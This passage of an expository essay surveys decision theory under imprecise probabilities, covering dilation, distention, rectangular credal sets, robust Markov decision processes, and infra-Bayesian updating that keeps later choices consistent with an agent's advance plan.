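Dilation concerns a single event, whereas distention, which Stewart and Nielsen study in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, concerns the whole set. They measure the set's spread by the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of its distributions give the same event. An observation distends the set if the spread grows after every possible result. Suppose the set contains two distributions over four outcomes, one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the other with 0.1, 0.1,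 0.2 and 0.6. The spread is 0.1. It rises to 0.167 if the agent learns that the outcome is one of the first two, and to 0.107 if the agent learns that it is one of the last two, so the set distends even though no event dilates.

Dilation can also occur without distention. In Walley's example, the tosses never match if *a* = 0 and always match if *a* = 1/2, so the spread is already 1 before the first toss and cannot grow. After we see the first toss, whether the tosses match depends only on how the second one lands, so all the uncertainty about matching becomes uncertainty about the second toss.

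Stewart and Nielsen suggest that a devious experimenter could exploit distention to frustrate a group that needs near-agreement before it can act. The members' opinions would end up further apart whatever the experiment showed. Under suitable conditions they would still converge in the long run, but the group might have to decide before then.

### Whether dilation is a mistake

In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that conditioning reveals uncertainty that was already there rather than creating it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and called dilation a diagnostic for indeterminacy hidden in the joint distribution. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* makes a similar defence, pointing out that dilation can occur only if the agent's evidence has not ruled out an interaction between the events. If the agent knows that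 Walley's two tosses are independent, *a* is 1/4 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

The philosopher Roger White gives an example meant to show that this defence is not enough. Someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a coin of unknown bias, and announces only whether the two match. If the unknown coin has probability β of landing heads, then learning that the coins match changes the probability that the fair coin landed heads from 1/2 to β. Since the agent allows almost any value of β, its probability for the fair coin widens from exactly 1/2 to almost the whole range between 0 and 1. White finds it absurd that comparing a fair coin with a completely unknown one should change the agent's opinion of the fair coin, and concludes that rational agents don't have imprecise probabilities.

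The philosopher James Joyce replies that the announcement is highly relevant evidence. If β is 0.9, for example, a match is nine times as likely to be two heads as two tails. Pedersen and Wheeler think each side is half right. With a single prior, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If we use a set of priors, however, learning one event may leave the range of probabilities for the other unchanged even though the events are dependent under some of the distributions. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that a modeller who knows the announcement is irrelevant in this weaker sense can build the set to reflect that, and they call dilation "improper" if it comes from a set that leaves out such knowledge.

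Joyce's reply convincingly explains what the agent should believe, since anyone who knew β would change their mind about the fair coin on hearing the announcement. But it does not justify how a maximin agent acts on that belief. If someone pays 0.45 for a ticket on the fair coin landing heads regardless of the announcement, their expected gain is 0.05 for every value of β. A maximin agent refuses the ticket after either announcement, because it applies a different worst-case β to each.

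Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* considers avoiding dilation either by changing the update rule or by accepting only credal sets that cannot dilate. The result about fair coins is a strong reason against restricting the sets. An update rule that takes the agent's earlier plan into account looks more promising, and a later section describes one.

### When an opponent controls the link

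Suppose an opponent in Walley's example must choose *a* before the first toss and keep both tosses fair. Setting *a* to 0 makes the ticket worthless after heads but certain to pay after tails. An agent that keeps its ticket is guaranteed an expected payout of 0.5. Selling for 0.05 protects the agent against a ticket that is worthless after both heads and tails, which the opponent cannot arrange.

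This doesn't mean the agent should use the evidence. Suppose it wins 1 for guessing the second toss correctly. If it always guesses that the second toss will match the first, an opponent who knows this can set *a* to 0, and the agent never wins. Always guessing heads guarantees an expected 0.5. An agent that updates prior by prior and then guesses at random also gets an expected 0.5, provided the opponent cannot see the guess before the second toss. Dilation does no harm in this game because there is no safe but poor option, such as the sale at 0.05, that the agent might choose instead.

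If the opponent can set the second toss after seeing the first, it can make the coin land tails every time. The ticket was then never worth 0.5, and the original set was wrong to fix the probability of heads at exactly 1/2. In the correct set, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after the first toss, so there is no dilation and a maximin agent never pays 0.45. (Sets that contain every such combination are called rectangular and are covered in the next section.) A designer therefore has to know what keeps the second toss fair. A long record of even results isn't enough, since an opponent may have had no reason to interfere until the agent bought a ticket.

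An opponent who can't influence any event can still link two unrelated ones through a bet. Suppose the agent's probability for G ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. Before tossing a fair coin that has nothing to do with G, the opponent sells the agent a ticket for 0.45. The ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads and G is true, or if it lands tails and G is false. The agent values it at exactly 0.5. After the toss, the ticket's lower expectation is 0.3 if the coin landed heads and 0.4 if it landed tails, so the opponent can buy it back for 0.31 or 0.41. The agent loses 0.14 on heads and 0.04 on tails.

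## When the best plan and the best later choice disagree

A maximin agent can choose a whole policy before it sees any evidence, or it can wait, update its set of priors and then choose an action. Both methods lead to the same actions when the agent has a single prior, but they can lead to different actions when it has several, and the agent may know this in advance.

### A prediction problem

In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent sees X and then predicts Y, each of which is 0 or 1. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, so its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y with that property. These include distributions where X determines Y and others where the two are independent.

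The best policy is to predict 1 whatever X is. It is right with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set. No policy can guarantee more, because X and Y are independent under one of these distributions, and no policy does better than 2/3 under that distribution.

Now suppose the agent waits, sees X and updates prior by prior. Whichever value X has, the probability that Y = 1 dilates from exactly 2/3 to anything from 0 to 1, because X and Y may always be equal or always differ. The same happens in Walley's example. Predicting either value outright now has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent tosses a fair coin instead and is right half the time.

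The coin protects the agent against two dangers: that Y is certain to be 0 when X is 0, and that Y is certain to be 0 when X is 1. No distribution in the set contains both dangers, since Y would then never be 1. The agent gives up a sixth of a point to insure against a combination that it knows to be impossible. (Maximality and E-admissibility permit predicting 1 after either observation, so an agent that uses them may keep to the plan, but neither rule requires it to.)

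The updated range also fails a calibration test. Grünwald and Halpern call an update rule calibrated if, across all the occasions on which the agent would report a given range for Y, the probabilities Y could actually have make up exactly that range. The agent that conditions on X reports "anything from 0 to 1" every time, but across those occasions the probability is 2/3. An agent that ignores X reports 2/3 and passes. They prove that, for every convex set, the agent can pass by sorting the possible observations into groups and conditioning only on the group. In the prediction problem, both values of X go in a single group.

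### An early bookie and a late bookie

Grünwald and Halpern trace the disagreement to two games against a bookie, who wins whatever the agent loses. In the first game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before anyone sees X. Chance then draws X from that distribution, the agent makes its prediction, and chance draws Y. In the second, the bookie waits until X has appeared and then picks any distribution in the set that gives the observed value a positive probability.

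In equilibrium, the agent plays its best advance plan against an early bookie and its best updated choice against a late one. Each policy is correct for its own game, both before and after the agent sees X. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing. A late bookie also learns X and may gain more from it than the agent does.

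| Policy | Guarantee against an early bookie | Guarantee against a late bookie |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin after seeing X | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A designer who wrongly assumes the bookie is early risks more than one who wrongly assumes the bookie is late. If the designer can assign a probability to the bookie being late, always predicting 1 is better when that probability is below 1/4.

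Against an early bookie, X can also be evidence of which distribution the bookie picked. In another of their examples, with convenient numbers filled in, the bookie has two options. X = 0 has probability 0.9 under one and X = 1 has probability 0.9 under the other. Under both, Y = 1 has probability 0.9 after the more likely value of X and 0.1 after the less likely one. If the agent sees X = 0, an early bookie has probably picked the option that makes 0 more likely, so Y is probably 1. The same reasoning applies to X = 1, so the agent can always predict Y = 1 and be right 82% of the time. A late bookie can pick either option after seeing X, so the agent learns nothing about Y from X and can guarantee only 50% accuracy.

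### Telling which bookie is present

In the prediction problem, a late bookie can make Y equal 0 every time by switching between distributions depending on X, even though each distribution gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. A designer should therefore ask what the figure of 2/3 describes. If two thirds of the parts in a sealed crate are sound and the agent draws one at random, the figure describes the outcomes themselves, and a late bookie cannot exist. If the figure describes only the methods open to an opponent, each of which would produce 2/3 if the opponent stuck to it, a late bookie is possible.

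It also matters whether anyone can still change Y once X is visible. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the other closed door. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when doors 2 and 3 both hide goats. But the car is in place and the host has acted before the contestant decides whether to switch, so any bookie must be early.

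Always switching wins with probability 2/3, however the host chooses which door to open. Grünwald and Halpern add a small fee for switching, which in their calculation the agent pays only when the switch loses. With a fee of 0.05, always switching is worth 0.65. An agent that updates prior by prior gives door 1 a probability between 0 and 1/2 once the host has opened a door. It then switches only 49% of the time, which is worth 0.49. An agent that ignores which door the host opened stays with door 1 to avoid the fee, and gets 0.33. The agent misses the best plan here whether it conditions on the evidence or ignores it, so it has to compare whole policies.

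Many agents face no opponent but don't know the distribution. The early game seems the better model for them, because a fixed but unknown distribution does not change in response to what the agent sees.

### Rectangular sets and their price

Grünwald and Halpern use two standards of agreement over time. Dynamic consistency, which they take from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, compares any two policies. If the agent likes one at least as much as the other after every possible observation, it must like it at least as much beforehand, and if the preference is strict after every observation, it must be strict beforehand. Time consistency, which concerns only the best policies, requires a policy to be maximin beforehand exactly when it is maximin after every observation. In the prediction problem, the agent violates both. After either value of X, tossing a coin has a better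 worst case than predicting 1 (1/2 against 0), but beforehand it has a worse one (1/2 against 2/3).

A rectangular set avoids such conflicts. It contains every combination of its own marginal distributions and its own conditional distributions. An opponent may take the probabilities for X from one member of the set, the probabilities for Y after X = 0 from another, and those for Y after X = 1 from a third, and the result still belongs to the set. The worst case then splits into parts:

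lower expectation of a policy = minimum, over the permitted probabilities of X, of the sum over values *x* of *p*(*x*) × (lower expectation of the policy's action after *x*)

A better action after any one observation can raise this sum but never lower it, so the best later choices together make a best plan. Suppose X = 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, Y = 1 has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 after X = 1 and between 0.1 and 0.3 after X = 0, and the set contains every combination of these probabilities. Whether the agent plans before seeing X or chooses afterward, it predicts that Y will equal X. This prediction is right with probability at least 0.6 after X = 1 and at least 0.7 after X = 0. In the worst case, X = 1 has probability 0.6, and the prediction is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64.

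Epstein and Schneider published the general result in 2003 for closed, convex sets in which every distribution gives every possible observation a positive probability. If such a set is rectangular, a maximin agent that updates prior by prior is dynamically consistent whatever its utilities are. Conversely, if an agent's preferences are dynamically consistent and otherwise of the maximin kind, some rectangular set represents them. Grünwald and Halpern prove a similar result for time consistency with a single observation. Without the positive-probability condition, a worst-case distribution may rule out some observation, and a plan that chooses badly after that observation can then have the same guarantee as one that chooses well.

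To make an agent consistent, a designer could replace its set with the smallest rectangular set containing it. In the prediction problem, this removes everything the agent knew. X can have any distribution, and Y can have any probability after either value of X, so the smallest rectangular set contains every joint distribution, including those in which Y is never 1. The agent now plans from the start to toss a coin, and its guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

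Knowledge of independence can be lost in the same way. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, X is a fair coin toss independent of Y, and the probability that Y = 1 is either 1/3 or 2/3. The smallest rectangular set containing both distributions also includes one in which Y = 1 has probability 1/3 after one result of the toss and 2/3 after the other.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will observe. The set for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the marble is red, but not if it will learn whether the marble is yellow. The probability of yellow can be as high as 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" can be as low as 1/3. Combining these extremes gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows it is exactly 1/3. The guarantee on a bet that pays 1 on red therefore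 falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

### Planning backwards in robust decision processes

The same condition determines whether a machine can plan one step at a time. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states. Its action in the current state sets the probabilities of the next state, and each move brings a reward. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables, and the agent maximises its worst-case total. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes how to plan by working backwards from the values of later states:

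value of state *s* = highest, over mixtures of actions in *s*, of the minimum, over permitted transitions out of *s*, of the expected value of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

This equation lets the opponent choose the transitions out of each state separately. If the set contains every weighted average of its members, the equation gives the correct worst-case value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors exactly when the set also contains every combination of these separate choices. This condition is rectangularity again, with states in place of observations. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also relates it to Epstein and Schneider's work on dynamic consistency.

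One of Grand-Clément's examples shows what goes wrong when one unknown number affects two states. A fair draw puts the agent in state A or state B, and the unknown number *p* lies between 0 and 1. In A, the agent's best action yields 1 − *p* on average. In B, it can take 0 or a gamble that yields 2*p* − 1 on average. An agent that plans for each state separately assumes the worst case in each, *p* = 1 in A and *p* = 0 in B, so it declines the gamble and guarantees 0. But *p* is the same in both states. If the agent plans to gamble half the time in B, its overall average is 0.25 for any *p*, because a worse result in one state comes with a better result in the other. Once the agent is in B, however, the plan has a worst case of −0.5, so declining looks better.

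Sets that link states can also make planning very hard computationally. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all such problems. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. In the proof, an opponent moves the agent around a network, and the probabilities of arriving in any given state must add up to 1. The agent earns a reward in only one state, so the opponent would ideally send it on a tour that visits every state once before returning to the reward. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore tell whether the network has such a tour, which is a standard hard problem.

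Opponents in these models differ in whether they can change their choice over time and whether they see the state before choosing. If the opponent in the example can change *p* every round but must set it before seeing whether the agent is in A or B, the agent can still guarantee an average of 0.25, but the guarantee falls to 0 if the opponent sees the state first. Grand-Clément proves more generally that an opponent who sees the current state and can change the transitions over time (a late bookie who plays again at every step) can hurt the agent as much as if the set were rectangular.

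An agent may be able to learn an opponent's choice if the opponent can never change it. In another example, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The opponent decides which action is the good one. If that decision is final, the agent can pick at random once, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees 4.29 in total, compared with 2.37 for an agent that picks at random every time. If the opponent can change the good action each round, no policy guarantees more than 2.37. The same is true if the opponent can fix the odds permanently at 50:50, because the agent then has nothing useful to learn.

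### Committing to the plan

An agent whose set isn't rectangular can work out its best policy in advance and carry it out without reconsidering. In the prediction problem this secures 2/3 against an early bookie. For a machine, the designer may only need to compute the policy once and prevent the agent from optimising again later. (There is also a way of updating that leads the agent back to the plan by keeping track of what it would have gained after other observations.)

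Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask what could justify taking the planned action after seeing the evidence. They prove that if a policy is optimal under maximin or minimax regret, and a least favourable prior exists, then each action the policy prescribes is the best choice after updating that prior on the evidence. The exception is evidence to which the prior gives probability 0. In the prediction problem, one least favourable prior makes X and Y independent. An agent with that prior still gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3 after seeing X, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. But this prior is derived from the decision problem and may not resemble the agent's beliefs.

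Lim and Park illustrate this with an example from the economist Jörg Stoye. A fair coin flip for each of 1,100 patients decides which of two treatments they get. The rule that minimises the largest regret is to add the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one, and pick the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Suppose the new treatment succeeds for 99 of 100 patients and the old one for 550 of 1,000. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, which is below 550, so the rule picks the old treatment although its success rate is 44 percentage points lower. Every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 points, a difference the data make wildly implausible.

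The example is a somewhat unfair test of the rule, since a fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park also find milder conflicts in real data. In an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, researchers told about half of them how many other men support women working outside the home. The men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. Adding the 7 informed men who signed up to the 15 uninformed men who didn't gives 22, one short of half the group, so under the minimax-regret rule the information should not be given. The same thing happened in 18 subgroups where a conventional one-sided test favoured giving it, two of them at the 5% level and the rest at the 10% level. The subgroups overlap and some of the differences are probably due to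 chance, but the conflict doesn't require a split as extreme as 1,000 to 100.

An agent that commits to a policy must therefore accept that some of its actions will look wrong afterward. That is tolerable if the agent chose the right set of priors and was right about when its opponent moves. But if the bookie in the prediction problem actually moved late, commitment lowers the agent's guarantee from 1/2 to 0.

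### Foreseeing later choices

An agent that cannot bind itself to a plan can at least predict what it will do. The economist Robert Strotz called such an agent sophisticated. In the prediction problem, it knows that it will toss a coin after seeing X. It values the coin toss at 1/2 but still values the plan of always predicting 1 at 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/6 for a device that holds it to the plan, or to avoid seeing X. Foresight helps the agent avoid traps that depend on its later choices, but does not recover the 1/6 it loses by tossing the coin.

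Lim and Park turn foresight into a decision rule. The agent needs a single probability distribution over what it might observe and, for each possible observation, a set of distributions to use afterward. To value a policy, it finds the policy's worst-case value after each observation, then averages these values using the single distribution. The later sets need not come from Bayes' rule and could, for example, come from a confidence interval. Under this decision rule, the best policy always consists of the best later choices.

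Lim and Park prove that an agent's preferences fit this rule if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. The agent maximises expected utility, with a single prior that gives every observation a positive probability, when payoffs depend only on what it observes.
2. If two policies differ only after one observation, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what both do after the others.
3. After each observation, the agent follows maximin.

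They also prove a version for minimax regret. It is stated in terms of choices from menus because the best option under minimax regret depends on the alternatives. When the later set is a confidence interval for the treatment effect, this version selects whichever treatment did better in the sample, so it avoids the awkward recommendations in both the medical example and the Saudi experiment.

The second condition excludes the policy that guarantees 2/3. If the agent will predict 1 after X = 1, then predicting 1 after X = 0 guarantees 2/3, while tossing a coin there guarantees 1/3. If it will toss a coin after X = 1, then predicting 1 after X = 0 guarantees only 1/3, while tossing a coin there guarantees 1/2. The best action after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after the other, because the two predictions hedge each other.

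The condition about a single prior over observations is also hard to meet when an agent has opponents. A designer may have good statistics on what a sensor usually reports, but an opponent who can influence the sensor can make those statistics irrelevant.

### Enlarging the set

The remaining response is to adopt the smallest rectangular set and treat it as the agent's real uncertainty. In the prediction problem, this agent also tosses a coin and gets 1/2. Unlike the sophisticated agent, it would pay nothing for a binding device, since it no longer believes that always predicting 1 is worth 2/3. The rectangular set is the right model of a late bookie, but if the bookie is early, the designer has made the agent consistent by discarding true information.

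*Partially Identified Ambiguity* considers sets of priors whose members all assign the same probability to each observation. For these sets, using maximin after each observation is equivalent to planning against the set's smallest rectangular enlargement. The paper shows when this enlargement, if we disregard the observations, implies the same priors over what the agent cares about as the original set.

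A plan's worst-case value may differ from the average of its worst-case values after each possible piece of evidence. Suppose a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. A regulator believes that the effect in the target population is within 1 of the study effect and averages 0 overall. Approving the policy yields the target effect and rejecting it yields 0, so approving regardless of the evidence has an expected value of exactly 0. Suppose the regulator then sees a report that identifies the sign of the study effect correctly with probability 0.9. After a negative report, the worst case for approval is −2.4, from a prior in which the target effect is −3 or +3. After a positive report, the worst case is +0.8, from a prior in which the target effect is −1 or +1. These average −0.8 because they come from different priors. The target effect averages 0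 under each prior, but not when the worst part of one is combined with the worst part of the other. The average worst case falls further as the report becomes more accurate, reaching −1 when the report is perfect.

The main theorem is that the enlargement preserves the original priors if and only if the set has partially identified ambiguity. Such a set gives a precise probability to each cell of possibilities that the evidence can't tell apart, and lets the distribution inside each cell vary independently of the distributions in the other cells. The regulator's set fails because the belief about the average links the two cells. If the average effect is −3 in the negative cell, it must be +3 in the positive one. The set in the prediction problem fails for the same reason, even if the agent knows X is a fair coin toss. The enlarged set then allows any overall probability of Y = 1 from 1/3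 to 1, although the agent knows it is 2/3.

Even with partially identified ambiguity, the enlarged set can give an opponent more freedom, because the distribution inside a cell may now depend on the observation. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* accepts this as genuine caution, since no evidence could rule it out. It does not accept adding priors that the agent had already excluded, and it recommends maximin after updating only for sets that pass the test. For these sets, a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one, so the agent never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence.

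## Updating so that later choices follow the plan

An agent that carries out its best advance plan without reconsidering doesn't need to update. An agent that reconsiders after every observation can still prefer what it planned if it keeps more information when it updates. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) gave the form of such an update rule, which infra-Bayesianism later rebuilt.

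### Fixing what would have happened otherwise

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach to comparing two options, *f* and *g*, after learning that an event E occurred. The agent first fixes an option *h* that determines what it would have got if E had not occurred. It then prefers *f* to *g* exactly when, before learning E, it would have preferred "*f* if E, otherwise *h*" to "*g* if E, otherwise *h*".

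With a single prior, *h* makes no difference because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, but with maximin it can reverse the ranking because it affects which distribution is worst. When *h* is what the agent had planned to do if E did not occur, the comparison after E is the same as the earlier comparison between whole plans, so the agent has no reason to abandon the best plan.

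Infra-Bayesianism turns this into arithmetic on each distribution in the set. The agent stores a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* gives each outcome a weight and *b* is a single number. At the start, the weights are ordinary probabilities and *b* is 0. When the agent learns E, it updates every pair without rescaling the weights:

(*m*, *b*) becomes (*m* restricted to E, *b* + the *m*-expected value of the plan on the branches that E excludes)

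To value an option under each pair, the agent multiplies each of the option's utilities by the corresponding remaining weight, sums the results, and adds *b*. It picks the option whose lowest value across the pairs is highest.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that the weights record how probable this branch was in advance, and the constant records expected utility in the scenarios that didn't happen. The agent needs both. Suppose the evidence has probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.01 under another, and an option is then worth 0.2 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Prior-by-prior conditioning ignores that the evidence was 50 times as likely under the first. But if the agent only scales the values down, they become 0.1 and 0.009, and the second distribution looks worse merely because the evidence was unlikely under it. If the plan earns 0.5 on the other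 branches under both distributions, adding the constant *b* gives 0.35 and 0.504, and the first is the worst case again. These totals are the expected utilities of the whole plan before the evidence arrived, which is why the agent's later choices agree with its earlier ones.

### The prediction problem again

In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem, the agent knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, and its best plan is to predict 1 whatever X is. Suppose it sees X = 0. For each distribution, *b* is the probability that X and Y are both 1, because the plan would have scored a point in that case. The set of distributions has four extreme points.

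| Distribution | Weight on Y = 1 | Weight on Y = 0 | *b* | Predict 1 | Toss a coin | Predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is always 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| X = 0 exactly when Y = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| X = 0 exactly when Y = 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X is always 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Predicting 1 is worth 2/3 under every distribution. Tossing a coin or predicting 0 does worst if X = 0 exactly when Y = 1, since either choice then misses points that the plan would have collected. The agent therefore predicts 1, as planned.

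An agent that updates prior by prior tosses a coin here, partly to guard against the distribution in which X = 0 exactly when Y = 0. The new rule keeps that distribution but gives it a *b* of 2/3, because the plan would always have succeeded after X = 1.

The rule also stops the trade that cost a maximin agent 0.40 in Walley's example. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the second of two possibly linked tosses lands heads, and after the first toss lands heads, an opponent offers 0.05 for it. If the agent would have kept the ticket after tails, keeping it now is worth 0.5 under every distribution, while selling it has a worst case of 0.025, when the tosses always match, so the agent keeps it. But if the agent had planned to sell after tails, keeping the ticket now has a worst case of 0.025 and selling it guarantees 0.05. The agent then sells, because the update holds it to its plan even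 when the plan is bad.

An agent with a rectangular set doesn't need the extra number, as long as every distribution gives the evidence a positive probability. The new rule doesn't protect the agent if the designer has mistaken a late bookie for an early one.

### Normalisation and Bayes' rule

A lower expectation should give a certain payoff of 0 the value 0, and a certain payoff of 1 the value 1. After the raw update this usually fails. To restore it, the agent works out what a payoff of 0 in every remaining outcome is now worth (call this *low*) and what a payoff of 1 is worth (*high*). Then

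normalised value = (raw value − *low*) / (*high* − *low*)

In the prediction problem, *low* is 0 and *high* is 2/3, so the three options are worth 1, 1/2 and 0 after normalisation. Their order stays the same because the agent applies the same subtraction and division to each.

If the set has only one member, *low* equals *b*, and *high* exceeds it by the probability of the evidence. Subtracting *b* and dividing by that probability gives Bayes' rule. For example, the agent that gave its coin a 0.45 chance of heads on the first toss gave two heads in a row a 0.225 chance. After one head, it values a ticket on heads for the next toss at (0.225 + *b* − *b*)/0.45 = 0.5, the same answer as before. Its plan for tails doesn't affect this value because *b* cancels out.

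When a set has several members, *high* − *low* is better understood as how much of the agent's guarantee is still at stake. If the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, each of which is a set, this difference also replaces the probability of the evidence in updating their weights. For example, if two hypotheses have equal weight and the amounts at stake under them are 0.6 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent can no longer improve the worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis's weight drops to 0, much as the meteor that ruins every option equally has no effect on a choice.

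If nothing is at stake under the whole set, normalisation fails because it would require dividing by 0. Suppose correct predictions pay only when X = 0, and the set contains a distribution in which X is always 1. After seeing X = 0, the agent gets no guidance because its guarantee is 0 whatever it predicts, even though the observation rules that distribution out. If every distribution instead gave X = 0 a probability of at least 0.1, the agent would toss a coin, with a raw guarantee of 0.05. A designer using this rule therefore has to be careful about including distributions that give probability 0 to observations that could occur.

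### Infradistributions

Aryal and colleagues call a pair of this kind an affine measure if its weights and *b* are all nonnegative. An infradistribution is, roughly, a closed convex set of such pairs that assigns the value 0 to a payoff of 0 and the value 1 to a payoff of 1, with all utilities scaled between 0 and 1. A credal set is the special case in which each pair's weights sum to 1 and *b* is 0.

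Two different sets of pairs can give the same worst-case value for each option. To avoid counting them as different beliefs, the full definition adds to each set every pair that would not lower the value of any option. Some of the added pairs have negative weights, with a *b* large enough to make up for them. In the prediction problem, for any payoffs between 0 and 1, no pair gives a lower value than the one for "X = 0 exactly when Y = 1", so that pair alone determines the agent's choices after it sees X = 0.

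On AXRP, Kosoy described a second definition of infradistributions, which Kosoy finds more elegant. A probability distribution can be seen as a rule that assigns an expected value to each possible schedule of payoffs. This rule is linear, so the value of an average of two schedules is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the value of the average can be higher than the average of the values, but never lower. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom expresses the same idea, that hedging can help but cannot hurt. Raising a payoff also never lowers the value.

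The sets contain infinitely many pairs, but a program doesn't have to store them all. Aryal and colleagues point out that the raw update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. Their program, which handles decisions with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, keeps only the corners that can produce a worst case. In the prediction problem, it would need four pairs before the observation and one after it. Combining hypotheses can take more computation, since a weighted mixture takes one pair from each hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with four corners each could produce about a million combinations.

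### Three answers to the same evidence

Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured using the best possible prize as *h*, rather than the plan, reasoning that a pessimistic agent would be disappointed to learn that E had occurred. This choice of *h* is equivalent to maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave E its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

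Pires instead defends prior-by-prior conditioning, arguing that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution unless it is sure the distribution is wrong. This rule has its own form of consistency, which requires that if an option is worth exactly *y* after E, then "this option if E, otherwise *y*" must also be worth *y* beforehand. Pires proves that, when every distribution gives E a positive probability, a maximin agent meets this condition only by updating prior by prior. In effect, the agent assumes that it would have got the option's own value if E had not occurred.

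Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version of Ellsberg's urn that distinguishes these rules. The urn holds 120 balls: 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent's probability for red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, then bets on black or red for a prize of 1. In one version of the choice, a yellow ball would have paid 0, and in the other it would have paid 1 whichever colour the agent backed.

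The best plan is to back black in the first version and red in the second. In the first version, backing black guarantees 1/3, while backing red guarantees only 1/4. In the second, backing red guarantees 2/3, because exactly 80 balls are red or yellow, while backing black guarantees only 7/12.

| Update | What the agent assumes it would have got on yellow | Bet if yellow pays 0 | Bet if yellow pays 1 |
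|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | the option's own value | black | black |
| Maximum likelihood | the best prize, 1 | red | red |
| Following the plan | what yellow really pays | black | red |

Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the remaining payoffs are the same in both versions. Decision theorists call a rule consequentialist if its choices depend only on the remaining payoffs. Such a rule gives the same choice in both versions, but the two plans require different choices. A maximin agent with these preferences therefore cannot both satisfy consequentialism and follow its plans.

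Hanany and Klibanoff's own solution uses no extra number. It applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the options the agent had and the one it chose. In the urn example, a single updated belief that gives black and red equal probability would make both plans acceptable. But suppose the agent could also take a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red, without changing what yellow pays. The best plans stay the same, but to follow them the agent must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. The evidence is identical in both versions, yet no single set of probabilities for the ball fits both.

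### Whether the updated state is still a belief

The prediction problem gives an even sharper example. After seeing X = 0, the agent that planned to predict 1 is left with a pair that has all its weight on Y = 1, which after normalisation is the same as being certain that Y = 1. An agent with the same original set but the foolish plan of predicting 0 after X = 1 is left with all the weight on Y = 0. Both agents saw X = 0, which does not justify certainty about Y.

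With this kind of updating, whether the agent accepts a sure gain can depend on what it would have been offered in a situation that did not arise. Suppose that after X = 0, and only then, someone offers it 0.9 for certain in place of the prize for a correct prediction. The agent refuses, because accepting would lower the guarantee of the whole plan from 2/3 to 0.6. Accepting could also have raised the plan's expected utility to as much as 0.97, but maximin ranks plans only by their guarantees. If the agent would have received the same offer after X = 1 and taken it, it accepts after X = 0 too, because accepting guarantees 0.9 and predicting 1 guarantees only 0.6.

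Kosoy replies to such objections that a critic could make a similar complaint about Bayes' rule. A prior is subjective, so one could also ask why today's beliefs should have any fixed relation to yesterday's. One reason is that an agent able to decide how its later self will reason would want that self to choose well by the agent's present standards. Bayes' rule achieves this for an agent with one prior, and the new rule achieves it for an agent with a set of priors. Hanany and Klibanoff likewise call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Under a single prior, the update doesn't depend on the plan or the utilities, but only because they cancel out.

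Another part of the defence is to expect less of a belief. On AXRP, Kosoy suggested thinking of probability distributions as "gadgets for taking expected values". An infradistribution also gives expected values, and they are correct for an agent that wants to maximise its original guarantee.

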